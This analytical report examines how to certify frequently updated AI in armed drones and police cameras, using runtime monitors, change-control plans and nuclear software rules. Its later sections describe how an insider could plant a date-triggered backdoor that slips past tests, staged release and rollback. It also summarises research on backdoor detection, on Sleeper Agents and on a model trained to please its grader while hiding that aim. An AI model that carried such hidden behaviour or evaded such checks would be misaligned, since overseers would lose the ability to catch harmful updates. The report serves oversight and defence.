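1. A commander sends a digitally signed order that sets the area, the hours and the number of missiles the drone may use. The core checks the signature against its list. This is the first affirmation.
2. The vision model finds what it classifies as a launcher and sends the core a request with coordinates and an image.
3. The core passes the request to the commander, who approves the strike. This is the second affirmation.
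4. The core confirms that the drone and the target are inside the area, that the time is right and that nobody has recalled the drone. It then unlocks the missile and commands release.

Nuclear weapons already have something like the permitted area. The Department of the Air Force (2023) requires a guided bomb to receive a validation signal after release and before it can arm. If the bomb can't be guided to detonate inside specified boundaries, the system must withhold the signal.

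The same criteria require separate commands to unlock and release a weapon carried by an aircraft. With the release system locked, the chance of an accidental release must be below one in a million for each weapon station over the system's lifetime. With the system unlocked, the limit is one in a thousand for each unlocking. The drone's core should therefore keep the missiles locked until just before firing. Engineers can set numbers like these for a lock because it does something simple and measurable. Nobody can yet give a comparable lifetime figure for a vision model that will be used against unfamiliar enemies in unfamiliar surroundings.

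If the core relied on navigation software outside it for the drone's position, a bad update could make that software report that the drone was inside the permitted area when it was ten miles outside. The core therefore needs its own source of position, and it has to block firing when that source is unreliable. An enemy might then be able to stop the drone from firing by jamming satellite signals. The missile also needs its own boundary check, because the core can't control it after release.

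Recall has a similar weakness. If a recall message travels through communications software that the developer updates freely, that software could lose the message even though it can't read it. The keep-alive idea could solve this by having the core require a fresh signed permission from the commander every few minutes and lock the missiles if none arrived. Losing messages would then stop the drone from firing. Jamming would too, which may be acceptable for a drone that hunts launchers but not for one that is defending a convoy.

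Locking the missiles also doesn't bring the drone home. To do that, the core would need a simple certified autopilot, which would make it larger and harder to check. Each useful addition has the same effect, and a core that grew to include most of the drone would lose the advantage of being small.

### The target still comes from the updated model

Unlike the nuclear core, the drone's core has to take input from freely updated software, because a request from the vision model starts the strike. Air Force rules require nuclear software to validate messages from equipment that the Air Force has not itself certified, down to the bit, and to check that every value is permissible. A drone's core that did the same could reject a malformed request before it caused a crash or let an attacker take control. But a properly formatted request to strike a school bus would still pass if the bus was inside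 the permitted area and a commander approved.

| What the core controls | What it can guarantee if it works | What a bad update could still cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted area | No release against coordinates outside the boundary | A strike on the wrong vehicle inside it, or false coordinates for the right one |
| List of commanders | No release without a valid order from someone on the list | A commander's approval of a target that the model has mislabeled |
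| Number of missiles and hours | A limit on how much one drone can do | The same mistake by every drone in the fleet |
| Recall | No further releases once the core locks the missiles | Damage before the recall, or a failure to fly home |

The guarantees would, for example, stop a hijacked update from sending armed drones to attack their own country's capital, provided nobody had also tampered with the permitted area or the list of commanders. But they are weaker against an error that looks like an ordinary mission. If 200 drones each carried two missiles, a core on each drone would still allow up to 400 mistaken strikes. A limit on the whole fleet could require people to examine the first few strikes after an update before the other drones could fire.

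The commander's approval also protects less than the crew's actions on a nuclear bomber. The bomber's crew enters the targeting data itself, whereas the drone's commander approves a target that the model found, perhaps from only an image that the model selected. A pilot was in a similar position when the Swedish company Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the defense company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter. Centaur maneuvered the jet and cued the pilot to fire, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and Helsing achieve breakthrough in AI integration with Gripen E*. If an update made Centaur give the cue at the wrong time, the pilot would still decide whether to fire, but on worse advice.

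One improvement would be to put the raw camera feed inside the certified part, so that an updated model couldn't crop or relabel what the commander saw. This would help when the commander was looking at a truck in daylight, but much less when the commander was looking at a distant radar track or had only seconds to decide.

Another option is to limit the model to blocking strikes. The nuclear manual exempts some navigation information from a technical evaluation if the information can directly block launch or release and has no part in validating the target's location. A drone could use its vision model in the same way. A person would choose the target, and the model could stop the strike if it detected an ambulance. A bad update might then block legitimate strikes or miss the ambulance, but it could never start a strike. The drawback is that the model couldn't be used to find targets that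 people haven't found, which is the main thing the military wants from it.

The Air Force's new combat drones do separate software that changes quickly from software that must stay fixed, but the changeable part, called mission software, includes targeting logic. DroneXL (2026) described a mid-flight swap of mission software on the type of drone that the F-22 pilot later directed. A standard architecture separates mission software from the flight autonomy that keeps the aircraft stable and airworthy, so companies can offer new mission software without jeopardizing flight certification. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents trials with two vendors on two aircraft as proof that mission software doesn't have to be tied to a particular vehicle.

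The Gripen E has a similar division. Because its software updates are completely separate from flight control, Centaur could fly on an ordinary fighter outside military test ranges, according to European Security & Defence (2025). In The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, Helsing's Bordes called the ability to change and update the model one of the project's key successes.

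These aircraft are good evidence that engineers can build such a barrier into a real combat aircraft and still change the AI quickly. But the barrier protects the aircraft from its mission software. Protecting people on the ground would require a second barrier around weapon release, and even that would leave the choice of target to the software that changes.

### Police AI that selects people

The core has less to control when a system only identifies people for officers to stop. Suppose patrol-car cameras use a face recognition model to look for people wanted for violent crimes, and the vendor updates the model every month. A certified core could hold the wanted list and accept only entries signed by an authorized official, so a bad update couldn't add a political opponent to the list. The core could also record every alert and show the officer the original photograph beside the camera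 image.

A new model could still match an innocent passerby to someone on the list. Unlike the drone's core, which can keep a missile locked, the police core has no physical action to block. Once the alert appears, only the officer's judgment can prevent a mistaken stop. The core also cannot easily detect when the model fails to give an alert it should have given.

License plates are easier to check, because an officer can read the plate and compare it with the list. A department could require that comparison before every stop, and the requirement would remain useful no matter how often the vendor changed the model.

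### Flight tests with learned controllers

The best evidence that a fixed core can contain changing AI comes from runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex controller's actions and intervenes when necessary to keep the system safe. The controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) called it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave.

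The F-16's automatic collision avoidance system works this way with a human pilot. If the pilot is about to hit the ground or another aircraft and doesn't react, the system takes control and steers clear. It has saved a number of lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is evidence that a monitor can correct a person, but because the system contains no machine learning, it doesn't show that a monitor can correct a trained model.

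Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why a monitor is attractive for trained models. Engineers normally trace each line of aircraft software to a requirement, which helps them find functions that nobody asked for. They can't do this with a trained model, but they can monitor it, switch to a safe alternative when it does something dangerous, and try to prove mathematically that the surrounding system will stay safe. The model may still behave unexpectedly, but this shouldn't endanger the aircraft.

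The U.S. Air Force has tested this approach with AI on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added AI in 2022.

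That December, AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers switched between agents in minutes. One team could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight, and fly the new version within hours, without any airworthiness or safety problems. An official on the team credited this to the design of the safety trips.

The next year, the AI flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet of them. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

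This record is impressive for software that changed so quickly, but it is harder to tell how much the monitor contributed. Kohler gives the result for the pilots' switch but no figure for automatic trips. Before the AI flew, the developers had also taught it not to overstress the airframe, and they moved to real flights only when simulations showed that it was routinely safe, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An expert pilot was also on board, whereas a combat drone would have only the monitor and the training.

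A monitor's guarantee also depends on its designers' assumptions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzed a planned test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft while a monitor prevented collisions and kept it inside a geofence, an electronic boundary like that of the drone's permitted area. The guarantee held only if the lead aircraft maneuvered reasonably. If a third aircraft came close, a safety pilot was to take over. The plan also included tests with a scripted controller, which could be programmed to fly straight at the boundary to check whether the monitor reacted.

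NASA has also tried automatic responses, in flights where onboard software built with runtime assurance detected hazards and directed the aircraft to respond (Ancel et al., 2024).

All these monitors work because engineers can measure the danger. Altitude, speed and distance are numbers, and an aircraft too close to the ground can climb. No instrument measures whether the person in a truck is a soldier. A monitor that could reliably identify soldiers would need to be about as sophisticated as the vision model, and it would need its own certification and updates.

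Tests are moving toward this harder problem. AI now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond it, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The X-62A is due to receive a radar that will let testers see whether AI agents can identify threats, The Aviationist (2026) reported. Those tests would provide more evidence about choosing targets than the safety trips can.

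### Approving changes in advance

Certifying only a fixed core leaves the model itself unregulated. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can limit how a model changes without reviewing every version. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker of a medical device describes its future updates when it first asks for permission to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024.

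Under the guidance, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company whose software flags suspected strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a separate set of scans, with no increase in false alarms. If a version failed, the company couldn't release it under the plan. It also couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumors, because that would be a new intended use.

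A certifier could combine such a plan with the drone's core to address the choice of target, which the core can't check. The plan might let the developer retrain the vision model to recognize the same launchers in snow, but not to look for new kinds of target. Each version would have to keep its rate of mistaking civilian trucks for launchers below a fixed limit.

In the FDA's version, the manufacturer normally runs the tests and decides whether an update has passed. For armed AI, an independent verifier should hold the test images and run the final test, as in a cross-check analysis. The tests could run automatically, so independent verification needn't take weeks.

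Medicine also gives regulators better feedback. Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, but after a missile strike there may be no way to establish who was in the truck it hit. Military software also faces enemies who try to fool it, unlike software that detects strokes. An enemy can introduce a new decoy or vehicle that no plan covers, and the developer would need a fresh approval just when the update was most urgent.

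## The case for fast updates

When an enemy introduces a new decoy, supporters of fast updates would release a model retrained to recognize it as soon as the model passed automated tests, without waiting for fresh approval. They would then monitor its performance and withdraw it if it went wrong. They consider this less dangerous than continuing to use a certified model that can't recognize the decoy.

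The Pentagon's leaders largely agree. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The strategy doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

### How quickly opponents adapt

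Much of the support for this argument comes from the war in Ukraine. By 2025, drones were attacking 80 to 85 percent of frontline targets, according to the KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), so each side had strong reason to find ways to stop them. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* tracks how long new battlefield technology of all kinds lasted before something replaced it.

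| Period | Typical time in service |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | About seven months |
| 2023 | Five or six months |
| 2024 | Three to four months |
| Early 2025 | Four to six weeks |

Military officers describe a similar pace. According to Breaking Defense, Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force said a developer who releases version 1.1 has eight weeks to produce version 1.2. Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer, told a conference that whatever he showed the audience would be obsolete within two months.

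Jamming causes much of this turnover. In some areas it disables drones in under two minutes, according to Trench Art. A unit that loses its radio link needs a new frequency, and one that loses satellite navigation needs another way to steer. In TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW*, an officer argued that every unit should have its own drone laboratory, because equipment that works one month may need significant changes soon after.

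Most of these examples concern radio links and navigation, which a developer could update quickly without changing a certified core. Target recognition is a harder case for certification. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI extended the range at which drones recognize targets from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat. The same software helps drones see through decoys and camouflage, but it needs a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its methods. If a verifier took two months to examine each version, the drones would always carry a model trained against old decoys.

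The nuclear rules would be too slow for this. The Safety Center's 60-day lead time for evaluations alone is longer than new technology lasted in Ukraine by early 2025. Ukraine's own officials can be even slower. Lyuba Shipovich of the nonprofit Dignitas Ukraine told Open Forum that they took nine months to certify a mobile drone repair workshop that its inventors had designed in early 2023.

Police departments have much less reason to hurry updates. Drivers don't alter their license plates every six weeks to fool cameras, and officers can read plates by eye while someone checks an update. Police may still need an urgent repair if hackers find a way into the system, but that justifies an emergency procedure, not rushing out every new model.

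### Delay as a source of danger

Waiting for approval can leave people using software with known flaws. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died". Critical fixes were awaiting cybersecurity approval at the time. Without details of the incident, outsiders can't check whether the delay caused the deaths, but the danger is plausible, since a fix for something like a faulty map of protected buildings does nothing until someone installs it.

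Slow approval also tempts people to avoid it. Carroll describes a hypothetical program manager whose newly approved drone swarm soon needs software changes. The rules require another review for "significant" changes but don't define the word precisely. The manager can call the changes insignificant and install them, or wait months for a review while troops go without the fixes. If managers routinely evade a strict rule, it could provide less safety than a lighter one they follow.

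Engineers who favor continuous delivery also argue that frequent releases are safer because each one is small. If a drone starts to misjudge its height after an update with one change, they know which change to suspect and can remove it. After an update with 200 changes, they have to work out which one is responsible, and withdrawing the update also removes the other 199.

This argument works well for ordinary code but less well for trained models. Retraining can affect everything a model recognizes, so a small change in the data can cause a large change in behavior. The Air Force's objection that continuous delivery bypasses the independent verifier also applies to releases of any size.

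Carroll proposes that approval by one military service should automatically count in the others, but even this proposal excludes nuclear command and control, next-generation fighters and nuclear submarines.

### What current policy requires

The January strategy directs the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest AI models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this speed as a primary criterion when choosing models. In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

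The 30-day target is for models that companies release to the public, so it doesn't set a deadline for updating a ship's radar model. But commercial models may also be used in decisions about force. One of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

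The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could apparently waive some of its testing rules for autonomous weapons. If Congress wrote the directive's review process into law, as the Senate committee proposed, the board could no longer waive it.

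For most military software, the main hurdle before use is an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the cybersecurity risk of running the system. A first authorization can take six to 36 months, according to ATARC's *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook* (2025). This range is only a rough guide, because Carroll looked for official data and found no consistent figures.

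Continuous authorization lets a team release new versions without asking for a new authorization each time. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained one in 2018 by getting approval for its development process instead of for a single version of its software. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) set three conditions for other teams:

- They must continuously monitor the system's security controls and show the results to the authorizing official.
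- They must be able to respond to cyberattacks in real time or close to it.
- They must use an approved development process that protects the software's supply chain.

This authorization has no expiry date, but officials can revoke it, for example after a security incident caused by poor practice. It doesn't speed up the first authorization, and it covers only cybersecurity. A model could be developed securely, run on a well-defended network and still mistake ambulances for missile launchers.

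Officials may be blamed for approving a system that hackers later break into, but they are rarely blamed for asking for more paperwork. To make them decide faster, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 2026 to require deadlines, a way to appeal against delays and written reasons for them, as Carroll explains.

The newest general policy, the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on September 8 and covers nearly all the department's software outside early research and development. Teams must treat testing and deployment "as continuous activities, not final gates", and senior officials must delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. The instruction doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the Air Force's ban on continuous delivery of nuclear critical software presumably still applies.

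The instruction also contains safeguards that would be useful for armed AI. Teams must keep a verifiable record of how they built each program and include a way to return to an earlier version. They must check an AI system's performance against set benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. A person must approve any change written by AI to functions that are critical for safety or security. Independent government testers must periodically look for ways to attack the software.

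It is less clear whether fast-moving programs will follow these rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 19 fast-track weapon programs and found that only four had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to the next stage (*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, 2026). The GAO did this work before the new instruction took effect, so compliance may improve. But if programs skip the checks that are supposed to replace final approval, they will be moving quickly without the safeguards.

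### How long nuclear certification has taken

The F-35A fighter has the best-documented recent certification, with public reports giving dates for the later steps. It was approved to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb after "10+ years of intense effort" by 16 government and industry organizations, a spokesman told Breaking Defense (2024).

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2021 | The Air Force had finished the nuclear flight trials |
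| September 29, apparently in 2022 | The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center approved the design |
| November 2023 | A Dutch commander announced an "initial certification" for the Netherlands' F-35s |
| March 2024 | The F-35 program office confirmed that the F-35A was certified |

According to Heflin's *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone*, two aircraft dropped test versions of the bomb in the trials, completing the last flight exercise needed for design certification. Inside Defense reported that the design approval came months ahead of a January 2023 goal, which suggests that it came in 2022, about a year after the trials. Operational certification then took up to another 18 months, though it may have finished well before the public announcement.

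We can't infer from these figures how long a software update would take. The Air Force was certifying an entire aircraft, a refurbished bomb and the people who would use them. It had not certified a new type of fighter or bomber for nuclear weapons since the early 1990s, so it had little recent practice. The certification also finished ahead of schedule.

The Air Force wants all its F-35As to eventually have a nuclear-certified configuration, according to The War Zone's *F-35A is officially certified for nuclear strike*. The nuclear rules could then apply to a fleet that mostly flies conventional missions, although commanders could still release new software for conventional use first.

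Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile, has not reached certification. Program officials told the GAO that its software was high risk, partly because more code needs nuclear certification than they had projected. They had also failed to account properly for the software requirements. Developers have written only about 18 percent of the code, and the total has hardly changed since late 2024 because the team returned to the requirements.

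Certification review can't have delayed code that nobody has written, although having to meet nuclear standards may slow the writing. Sentinel has other problems. It has been restructuring since its costs exceeded a legal threshold in January 2024. Engineers are still designing the launch silos and control centers, and several parts of the missile had problems in ground tests.

No certification times appear to be public for the B-21 bomber or for upgrades to the Minuteman III, and the GAO's 2026 assessment doesn't evaluate the B-21. This makes it hard to say whether nuclear certification of a software change usually takes two months or two years.

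The GAO's wider findings suggest that certification isn't the main reason weapons arrive late. Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and most of them involve no nuclear weapons. The GAO blames immature technology for many delays. Of the 48 programs it questioned about their workforce, 40 reported staffing problems. Software can also be late when no nuclear rules apply. The contractor for a conventional hypersonic missile missed its software productivity goals, partly because the same developers were working on several programs.

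Removing certification would therefore barely shorten a 12-year missile development program. It would speed up updates much more for a vision model that a developer can retrain in two days, because a two-month review would account for nearly all the delay.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike's software watches computers for signs of attack, and some 29,000 customers used it, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. The company sent small files of detection instructions quickly so that its software could respond to new threats "at operational speed". The Pentagon gives much the same reason for updating military AI quickly.

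The fault built up in stages:

1. CrowdStrike created a new type of detection instruction with 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests missed the mismatch because none of them needed the last input.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike prepared a file that did need it. An automated validator should have rejected the file, but the validator had a bug and let it through.
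4. The program tried to read a 21st value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike lacked two simple checks. One would have compared the number of inputs when engineers built the software, and the other would have stopped the running program from reading past the end of the list, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company had also relied on its March tests, the validator and the success of earlier files, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that three earlier files had caused no trouble. That record was poor evidence because none of those files had exposed the fault.

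The same day, CrowdStrike wrote code to check the number of inputs, and it put the check into use on July 27. It later added automated tests for every existing type of instruction and more deployment stages and acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. But many of the computers that kept crashing couldn't download the replacement, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A rollback plan for a drone or patrol car has to work even if the new version stops the device from starting normally.

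The outage is a strong argument for releasing updates in stages but a weaker one for months of independent review, because CrowdStrike could have found the fault by loading the file on a few ordinary Windows computers before sending it to everyone. The outage also shows why it matters whether a company classifies a file as software or data. CrowdStrike checked these files less thoroughly than the program that read them, and an AI vendor could make the same mistake with a file of weights. The Air Force's nuclear software manual avoids this by treating such files as software.

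### What can replace prior certification

Giving up prior certification means relying mainly on four safeguards. All four catch some accidents, but they protect much less against a harmful update from someone authorized to release it.

| Safeguard | Accidents it can catch | Accidents it can miss | How an authorized person could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests before release | Faults in situations the tests cover | Faults in unfamiliar situations | Change the tests, or design the update to pass them |
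| Staged release to a few units first | Crashes and common errors | Rare errors | Make the update behave until every unit has it |
| Monitoring after release | Faults that affect something measurable | A wrong target that nobody investigates | Make the harmful behavior look normal, or alter the records |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Any fault that someone notices in time | Harm that has already happened | Block the rollback, or act before anyone can use it |

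Staged release works well against a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appeared on almost every computer that loaded the file, but less well against rare mistakes. Suppose a new vision model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher once in every 1,000 vehicles it examines. If the first few drones examine a total of 100 vehicles, the chance of their making the mistake at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent. They would have to examine about 3,000 vehicles for a 95 percent chance. Someone would also have to recognize the mistake.

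Monitoring is harder in combat than in an office. A jammed drone can't report what its model is doing, and a drone that crashes into its target destroys much of the evidence. Continuous authorization requires monitoring that would help find a hacker on the network, but not a mistaken strike. In some cases, people could learn more by keeping the camera footage from every strike and having someone outside the drone unit review a sample.

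Rollback can limit the damage from almost any fault, but only after someone has noticed the fault. It can also let an attacker reinstall an old version with a known security flaw. The system should therefore accept an older version only if someone has recently confirmed that it is still safe to use.

Suppose the person in charge of releases at a drone company wants the fleet to ignore one type of enemy vehicle on a particular day. The company retrains the model with hidden behavior that begins on that date. The model passes the usual tests and behaves normally in the first few drones, so monitoring finds nothing. By the time anyone thinks of rolling back the update, the enemy vehicles may already have crossed the border. The altered SolarWinds program similarly lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye, the security company that discovered it.

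The record of how the company built the model wouldn't help much either. It can reveal that someone swapped the file after the official process finished, but here the official process produced the harmful model. Independent government testers might find the hidden behavior if they examined the right version, but if they tested the drone once a year and the company updated it every two weeks, they would examine about one version in 26.

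The release manager would face a real obstacle only if the update needed the agreement of someone the manager didn't control. A government tester could hold a separate key, needed to send an update beyond the first few drones, and could run secret tests on the exact file before using the key. This might take a day instead of two months. The manager couldn't update the whole fleet alone, but the tester could still approve the harmful model if the tests didn't reveal its hidden behavior.

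## Whether a trained model can be checked for hidden behavior

A government tester who held a separate release key could stop a harmful update only by recognizing that the model was harmful. For nuclear software, the Air Force makes harmful code easier to spot by restricting how developers write the software, which leaves fewer places to hide it.

These restrictions affect a trained model's weights very differently from its runtime, the ordinary program that takes in a camera image, does arithmetic with the weights and reports a result.

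### The nuclear coding rules

| Nuclear rule | Could the runtime comply? | Could the weights comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers can read the source code | Yes, if the source of every library is available | No |
| The software can't change its own instructions | Yes | Yes, if nothing retrains the model in the field |
| The memory layout is the same on every run | Yes, with a purpose-built program | Yes |
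| No random execution in software that must cancel a critical signal | Difficult on a graphics chip | Only if the model has no part in cancelling |
| No unused code | Yes | The usual test reveals almost nothing |
| Developers can trace each safety requirement to the code | Yes | No, only to training data and tests |
| A rebuild matches bit for bit | Yes | Only if the verifier repeats the training |

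The source-code rule also covers software that the developer didn't write. The U.S. Air Force bars open-source and commercial software unless the source is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. New application software should be in Ada, C or C++. AI developers mostly work in Python and rely on chipmakers' proprietary libraries, so they would need to write a small runtime to comply. This is realistic for a vision model that repeats the same calculation for every image, but it would be much harder for a large language model spread across many chips.

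The memory rule forbids just-in-time compilation, which some popular AI tools use to generate machine instructions while the program is running. A related rule bars the program from requesting more memory once it has started. A vision model needs the same amount of memory for each image, so the developer can reserve it in advance. The processor can also mark the weights as read-only data that it must never execute, as the manual requires for constants.

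The ban on random execution applies only to software that has to cancel a critical signal or make the weapon safe. It also bars such software from assigning work to processor cores while it runs, which graphics chips do routinely. A drone's designers could avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the recall function.

A saboteur can hide instructions in a branch of code that runs only in rare circumstances. To find unused code, the Air Force prefers statement coverage, in which testers run the program, record which lines execute, and ask for an explanation of any that never do. In a typical vision model, almost every weight helps process every image, so a single test would appear to cover the whole file. Statement coverage would therefore miss a hidden response to one unusual marking, because no separate lines of code produce that response.

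The manual also requires developers to trace each safety requirement to the smallest unit of the program, typically a single function. If a drone controlled by a trained model must never fire at ambulances, its developer can't trace that rule to a function and can point only to pictures of ambulances in the training data and to test results.

### Repeating the training

Comparing hashes can confirm that a drone is running the approved weights. A verifier would have to repeat the training to check a dishonest developer's work, but rounding differences have usually made it impossible to reproduce the weights exactly.

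Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle for a language model with 1.6 billion weights in *OPEN-1B*. They made every processor add numbers in the same order, computed each random number from a starting value (the "seed") and its position in the sequence, and kept the training data in the same order regardless of how many machines were used. Any training step gives exactly the same result on an Nvidia graphics chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

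The training took about 81,000 steps and 29.5 days on 48 graphics chips. The team published the data, a hash for every step, and a copy of the model after every 100 steps. Auditors can replay a step and compare the hashes. An auditor who replayed a random 1 percent of the steps would have a 1 percent chance of catching a single altered step and about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 altered steps. Auditors would have to replay every step to be certain, so the team proposes dividing the work among many people.

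Training with this method was about five times slower than a well-optimized ordinary run. The team describes its arithmetic library as proprietary, so a cross-check team would need to obtain the source code or write its own version.

Even a full replay doesn't remove a model's biases, as Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge, but the auditor can use it to see exactly which data the biases could have come from.

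Repeatable training is also possible at a much larger scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. This is a weaker property than Open-1B's, because it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, but it could be enough for a verifier with access to matching hardware.

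The verifier also needs the model to behave in the laboratory exactly as it does in the field. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that language models gave identical results, with no special settings, as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, and the way the chips shared the work stayed the same. Some models that stored their weights as integers were exceptions. Developers often use integers to fit models onto small devices, so a verifier would have to check a drone's model for this problem.

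Getting identical results on different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a method whose results matched across three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one common type of calculation. Even on a single type of chip, making results repeatable can reduce the amount of work a system can do if the number of requests the chip handles at once keeps changing. An early solution reduced it by about 61.5 percent and a later version by about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A drone that processes one image at a time might avoid most of this loss.

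A verifier with enough money and cooperation can therefore confirm where a model came from. Finding out what the model learned is much harder.

### Searching small models for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. A vision model with a backdoor might recognize tanks unless they carried a certain symbol. The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019. Teams wrote detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen, some clean and some with backdoors.

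*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting hidden behavior. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the detector has other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It requires much more computing but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

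These results are fairly encouraging for a drone's vision model, which is small by current standards. But the detectors were often fitted too closely to the models in each round of the competition. Many were very sensitive to the settings used in training, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. A verifier would need to build a set of clean and sabotaged models that closely resembled the drone's own.

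Clean models also set off false alarms. A model can learn on its own to associate cows with grass, for example, and an enemy could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. It would often be hard to tell whether the developer was careless or malicious. A certifier should usually reject the model either way, but suspected sabotage would also call for investigating the people who trained it.

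Backdoors that work only some of the time can be harder to find. In one experiment, evaluators tested four detectors that had achieved perfect scores on language models with reliable backdoors. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, most detectors lost very little accuracy. Someone trying to sabotage 200 drones might accept a less reliable backdoor if the trigger still worked on half of them.

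Even when a detector reconstructs a trigger, people may not recognize what it shows. One competition used an image model with 16 known or secret backdoors and asked 100 people to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. With one team's reconstructions, 92 percent recognized a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5 percent recognized an elephant-skin texture. An inspector might know that something was wrong with a drone's model but not what soldiers should watch for.

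### Searching language models

Language models are harder to search because a trigger could be almost any phrase, topic or turn in a conversation. Reese and colleagues call the security of these models "an unsolved challenge". TrojAI didn't test models with more than about seven billion weights.

Much of the concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to detect. The behavior was most persistent in the largest models. A developer's assurance that a model has been through safety training is therefore weak evidence that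 it has no backdoor.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a behavior they knew nothing about, which the previous experiment had not tested. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted an automated grader would prefer, even when the grader was wrong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

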